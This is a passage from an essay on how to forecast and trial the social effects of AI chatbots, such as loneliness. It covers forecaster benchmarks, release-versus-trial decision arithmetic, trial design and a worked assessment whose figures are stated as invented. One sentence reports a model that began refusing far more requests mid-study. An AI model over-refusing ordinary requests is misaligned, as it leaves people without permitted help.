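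The choice of trials should depend on the theories, not on whether forecasters disagree. A test limited to questions on which experts disagree would probably have left out the sycophancy study. Most researchers were wrong about the direction of the effect in that study, which is the kind of mistake the test is meant to catch.

A fair benchmark is to always predict whichever direction turns out to be more common among the disputed trials. If 60% of them find a benefit, that strategy will be right 60% of the time, and a forecaster has to beat that to show any skill.

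The trials would have to be fairly large, because noise can make a correct forecast of direction look wrong. If the true effect were 0.05 SD and the standard error 0.04, this would still happen in about one in nine trials. Leaving out every uncertain result would be a poor solution, because the remaining trials would be those with large effects, whose direction is easier to predict.

The test would also need about 85 trials to have an 80% chance of telling a forecaster who is right 65% of the time from someone flipping a coin. About 30 would be enough for a forecaster who is right 75% of the time. Dozens of questions about one trial don't count as dozens of trials, because a forecaster who misjudges how people use a chatbot will tend to get all of them wrong.

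A few suitable trials already exist. At least five of the 21 papers that Astra forecast tested AI tools, and two of those have titles that don't reveal the direction of the effect: *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* and *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* Vivalt kept the forecasts and results, so it would be easy to check whether Astra predicted the right direction, though two trials would provide little evidence.

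Researchers could also test AI forecasters on finished trials by using older models. GPT-5.1's reported training cutoff is September 2024, before METR's first trial, the recruitment trial and the sycophancy study produced any results. It could forecast those results without having seen them, and researchers could compare its forecasts with those of the people who got the direction wrong. But these trials became well known partly because people had failed to predict them, so any forecaster that makes different mistakes from those people would look better than it should. GPT-5.1 was also the least accurate of the six models that Vivalt tested.

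The test should score forecasters' ranges as well as the direction they predict, because scoring only the direction would hide some errors. Merrill and colleagues found that in the strategy game, more capable models looked better on yes-or-no questions and worse when the scoring covered the whole range of outcomes. The direction of an effect is also a yes-or-no question. A forecaster could correctly say that a chatbot will probably reduce loneliness and still give far too little chance to a large increase in loneliness.

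## What should an assessor do when the sign is unknown?

An assessor who can't tell whether a chatbot will help or harm must still approve its release, block it, or gather better evidence first, usually by delaying the release until a trial has finished. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is how much better they can expect the decision to turn out if they learn a given fact first.

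### What is a forecast worth?

Suppose an assessor considers many products whose true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread of s. Approving all of them achieves nothing on average, because the harms cancel the benefits. Blocking them all achieves nothing either. If the assessor approves only the products with a positive forecast, the expected gain per product considered is:

expected gain = r × s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × r × s

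Let r be the forecast correlation. Correctly shrunk forecasts have a spread of r × s. The assessor approves the half with positive forecasts, which average about 0.8 × r × s, and gains nothing from the rest.

A forecaster with perfect knowledge (r = 1) would gain 0.4 × s, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would gain half as much. The second forecaster gains this much despite getting the direction wrong one time in three, because those errors are more common for products with small effects, where they matter less.

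A good trial might have a correlation of 0.9 and so capture 90% of the value, but people go without the product while it runs. If the delay uses up a fraction d of the product's useful life, waiting is better when:

0.9 × (1 − d) > 0.5

Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than about 44% of the total gain (1 − 0.5/0.9). If a newer model will replace the chatbot after 18 months, the trial can take up to eight months. For a product that people will use for ten years, the trial can take more than four years.

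But a correlation of 0.9 requires a large trial. If s is 0.05 SD, a simple comparison of final scores needs about 3,400 people in each group. With about 90 in each group, as in Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, the correlation would be only about 0.3, and the assessor would have waited for evidence that is worse, on its own, than the forecast they already had.

The case for waiting also depends on effects averaging zero. If the average effect is positive and as large as the spread, as it may be for ordinary social programmes, approving projects with perfect knowledge of their effects would produce only about 8% more benefit than approving everything. A regulator therefore has much less reason to demand a trial for a reading programme that resembles many successful ones than for a companion chatbot.

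### Releasing while measuring

An assessor can also allow a release and run the trial at the same time, as long as some people go without the product as a comparison group. The table compares this with the other options when the trial takes 30% of the product's useful life. Each figure is a share of what an assessor with perfect knowledge from the first day would gain, assuming that errors in the forecast and the trial are independent.

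| Policy | If withdrawal ends the harm | If nothing can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release if the forecast is positive, and never measure | 50% | 50% |
| Hold every product back until its trial ends | 63% | 63% |
| Release if the forecast is positive, run the trial anyway, then follow its result | 78% | 64% |

If withdrawing the model ends the harm, early release with a trial is clearly best. It scores 50% during the trial, when the assessor has only the forecast, and 90% afterwards, when the trial's result is known, for an average of 78% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90%).

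If nothing can undo the harm, the trial can't help people who have already received a harmful product. It can still lead to the release of good products that were held back because of a wrong forecast, so early release does about as well as waiting. This column also covers a company that could withdraw a harmful chatbot but refuses to.

Early release can also make the trial worse. Once programmers relied on AI, METR struggled to find any willing to work without it, and people may find an AI companion even harder to give up. In this example, early release is better than waiting only if the evidence gathered afterwards has a correlation of at least 0.69.

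The balance changes much more if harms matter more than benefits. Suppose the assessor counts a rise in loneliness as five times as bad as an equal fall is good. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with actual effects, releasing every product forecast to reduce loneliness would then be worse than releasing none. The assessor should release a product only if its chance of harm is below about 26%.

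With that stricter rule, the forecast captures only about 15% of the value of perfect knowledge, while the trial captures about 80%. Waiting for the trial is better than relying on the forecast alone unless the delay eliminates more than about four-fifths of the gain. The weight of five is a moral and political choice that can't be derived from any forecasting record.

### Hold back, correct later or test first

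Holding a product back until harm is unlikely is easiest to justify when the possible damage is large and lasting, and when people can learn about that damage without using the product. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. In the model, adoption should be gradual and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

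Time can also help people prepare. Researchers may develop safeguards, and schools may work out which homework still teaches something when pupils can use a chatbot. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments made the broader demand that developers build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive".

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) quotes that letter and argues that it looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. The good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, but the point about learning is harder to rebut. Nobody can measure how much chatbot use replaces time with friends until people use chatbots. A country can wait and learn from another country's experience, but only if some country doesn't wait.

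People who favour releasing a product and correcting it later start from that problem. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that learning about harms mainly from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because people get the benefits earlier and regulators find the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible, as the table also suggests.

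But this policy only works if somebody measures the effects and acts on them. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that researchers who build AI for good causes often stop at deployment, without rigorously checking whether it helped. Commercial developers have even less reason to look for harm in a popular product. Gans also wants developers to look for harms. In a 2024 article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he called for more small-scale experiments to find them early enough to limit the damage.

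That is close to the third position, a trial before general release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a product immediately and testing it on a restricted basis. If the product is tested, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this approach achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on harm does not, because developers disagree about how risky their products are and the regulator can't observe what they expect.

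Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, as a compromise, a limit on how far a firm can expand in each period. The regulator raises the limit as good evidence arrives and holds it down if the evidence is bad. Their model assumes that the firm cares more about success, or less about failure, than society does, and that nobody can reverse an expansion. Such a firm is eager to expand, so if it stays below the limit it probably has a good reason, and the regulator can safely let it. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately learns.

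Supporters of these three positions disagree less about a small first step than about what should follow it. Giving a chatbot to 2,000 people lets regulators learn from real use while exposing few people to harm, so all of them could accept it. They will disagree again if the most important harm appears only when millions of people use the product, because further expansion is then the only way to learn about that harm and may also make it impossible to undo.

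### What trials can and cannot show

Testing a model without its users is a poor substitute for any of this. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a study in which 1,298 people tried to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. AI models did well alone, but people who used them identified relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources. Some users left out information the model needed, and some didn't follow good advice.

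The simplest trial of a released product gives access to randomly chosen people. It is cheap and precise, but the control group can often get a similar product elsewhere. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. One interviewee contrasted these trials with drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug. If 30% of the control group use a rival chatbot with the same effect, the trial will measure only 70% of the effect of having a chatbot.

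Effects can also spread from users to other people. If a pupil with a chatbot stops joining in at lunch, a classmate without one may become lonelier too, and a trial that compares the two will understate the harm.

Researchers can capture effects within a school by randomly choosing whole schools to receive access, but this makes their estimates less precise. Suppose 100 schools with 200 pupils each take part, and 5% of the variation in loneliness is between schools. The 20,000 pupils then provide about as much information as 1,800 pupils assigned individually, and including more pupils from each school would add little.

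An assessor can also vary the share of pupils who get access to a chatbot, for instance none in some schools, a quarter in others and three-quarters in the rest. Comparing pupils without access across these schools shows how other pupils' use affects them. If the effects spread beyond individual schools, the assessor can vary access by region instead, but a country has few regions, so this would detect only large effects.

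Many companies could run such comparisons with little extra effort, because they already release products in stages. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called these staged releases an underused opportunity. The company should choose the order of access at random, because if it starts with its most eager customers, later differences between groups may reflect who those customers are rather than what the model did. The comparison also ends when the last group gets access, so a company that completes its release in three weeks can't use it to learn about effects that take six months to appear.

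#### Effects that change with use

Some effects reverse as people get used to a product. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of tools that advise people on decisions, and only 51 dealt with this problem. They propose measuring four effects at any given time:

- The immediate effect compares people using the tool for the first time with people who have never had it.
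- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users.
- The global effect compares long-term users with people who have never had the tool, so it is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool after long use with people who never had it.

If a chatbot improves wellbeing by 0.06 SD at first and habituation then lowers it by 0.08 SD, a short trial would show a benefit even though the global effect is a loss of 0.02 SD.

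Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect was designed for decisions such as diagnoses, but it could also help regulators tell whether a chatbot's harm is reversible. If former users are lonelier than people who never had a chatbot, withdrawing it has not undone the harm, at least so far. The trial in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI can't show whether this happens, because it had no comparison group of people who had never used AI.

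To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the tool throughout the trial, give others no access, and have the rest start or stop at randomly chosen times. This design needs more participants because fewer of them contribute to the estimate of the global effect. It assumes that the tool doesn't change during the trial and that one person's use doesn't affect another's decisions, but neither assumption is safe for a companion chatbot.

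#### Models that change during the trial

Developers often change a model without telling researchers. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun refusing far more requests while the researcher's team was still planning its study. If a change reaches all participants at once, the trial can still measure the effect of access to a changing service. That may be what a regulator needs, because customers will buy the service, not a fixed version of it. If some participants get the new version earlier than others, the result is much harder to interpret.

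For cases where almost nobody is willing to go without AI, the forum post *Cyborg evals* suggests comparing users of the current model with users of the next one. This fits the decision a developer faces when it replaces a model, but it can miss harm that builds up slowly. If ten successive updates each raise loneliness by 0.01 SD, each trial will probably detect no effect, yet users will end up 0.10 SD lonelier. A small group that stays on an old version, or goes without a chatbot, would make that total easier to detect.

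#### From one trial to a whole society

Mukundan and colleagues argue that a successful trial supports a claim about only one intervention, outcome and setting. For example, a trial showing that AI summaries save doctors time doesn't show that the summaries are safe. Applying a result to other people or places requires further evidence about how they differ from those in the trial and what stays the same.

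This can greatly reduce the value of waiting. Suppose a trial's result has a correlation of 0.9 with the effect on individual users, and that effect has a correlation of 0.6 with the society-wide effect. If the result is related to the society-wide effect only through the effect on users, its correlation with the society-wide effect is 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6). A forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the society-wide effect would do almost as well, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than about 7% of the gain.

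*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for running and reporting randomized trials of AI. Researchers should state in advance what effect they expect, including its direction and size. They should also record harms in the same way in both groups, check whether more people drop out of one group than the other, and decide beforehand what would make them pause the study. These rules are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials.

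Two of the guidelines' recommendations would work badly for a companion chatbot. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when researchers have no better estimate. At their recommended threshold of p < 0.005, about 220 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.35 SD. But many effects on loneliness in this field are 0.10 SD or smaller, and detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take about 2,700 people per group.

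The strict p-value threshold works well for its purpose, preventing false claims in a young field. But it would be a dangerous rule for deciding when to withdraw a product, because evidence can show that a chatbot is probably harmful long before reaching that threshold.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a developer wants to release a companion chatbot for adults. The numbers in this example are invented. The assessor first asks how six months of access will change the average loneliness of adults who sign up, compared with no access. A trial can answer this question.

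The assessor then writes down both possible effects, so that the forecasters don't consider only the more obvious one. The deployment may comfort people who would otherwise be alone, and it may also reduce the time people spend with each other.

The developer's staff, a group of loneliness researchers and an AI model now make separate forecasts before seeing each other's answers. Negative numbers mean less loneliness.

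| Forecaster | Change in loneliness (SD) | 80% range | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | −0.12 | −0.25 to 0.01 | 12% |
| Loneliness researchers | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 | 58% |
| AI model | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.09 | 37% |

The average forecast is about −0.04 SD. If past forecasts of this kind were typically twice as large as the actual effects, the assessor halves it to −0.02 SD. The assessor keeps an 80% range of −0.14 to 0.10 because the forecasters may share errors. This implies about a 40% chance of harm, well above the 26% limit for an assessor who weights harm five times as heavily as benefit. The assessor therefore refuses a general release but allows a trial.

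#### The measure that separates the channels

Measuring loneliness alone would show whether the chatbot helped or harmed participants, but not why, so the assessor also asks them to keep diaries of the time they spend with other people. If earlier experiments found that an hour with the chatbot relieves loneliness a quarter as much as an hour with a person, the assessor can accept up to a quarter of chatbot time coming out of time with people. For participants who use the chatbot five hours a week, losing more than 1.25 hours a week with other people would be a warning sign.

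This measure may also give an earlier warning, since people can start cancelling plans before they feel lonelier. The diaries would miss a chatbot's effect if it only made human company less enjoyable, as the agreeable chatbot did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, so the assessor should also ask people how much they enjoy that company.

#### When to expand and when to stop

The developer randomly assigns 4,000 adults on a waiting list either to get the chatbot for six months or to keep waiting, with half in each group. Another 1,000 adults get it for only three months, and know this from the start. The assessor checks how they are doing after they lose access, because people can become attached to a chatbot and withdrawing it may hurt them.

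Before the trial begins, the assessor publishes these rules:

- If the chance that the chatbot increases loneliness is below 26%, the developer can expand to randomly chosen towns, and researchers will survey non-users there too.
- If the chance is above 50%, the developer must stop new sign-ups and plan a gradual withdrawal.
- If it is in between, the trial continues without expanding.

Suppose that after six months, people with the chatbot are 0.03 SD lonelier than those without it, with a standard error of about 0.03. Combining this result with the earlier forecast gives about an 80% chance that the chatbot increases loneliness. The developer therefore has to stop, even though the trial result is not statistically significant and a company might announce that it found no evidence of harm. If loneliness had instead fallen by 0.05 SD, the chance of harm would have been about 6%, and the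 developer could have expanded.

Rare and severe harms need a separate rule because a trial of 2,000 users is too small to exclude them. Even if none of the users attempts suicide because of the chatbot, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 670, or about 1,500 attempts among a million users. Independent reviewers should examine each serious incident, and the developer should expand slowly enough for them to spot a pattern.

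#### Publishing the score

The assessor reports the result in the form the guidelines recommend and states its limits. Among adults on the waiting list, six months of access to this chatbot changed average loneliness by 0.03 SD compared with no access (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09). Claims about teenagers, non-users or longer use would need more evidence.

The assessor also publishes how far each forecast was from the result. The developer's staff missed by 0.15 SD, and the result was outside their range. The AI model missed by 0.06 SD and the researchers by 0.01 SD, while a forecast of no effect would have missed by 0.03 SD. The error in the trial's estimate is about as large as some of these differences, so the assessor can't conclude from one result that the researchers are better forecasters than the AI model.

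A useful record will require many such trials. It also has to include the products that developers withdraw, because leaving them out would lead later assessors to expect benefits too often.
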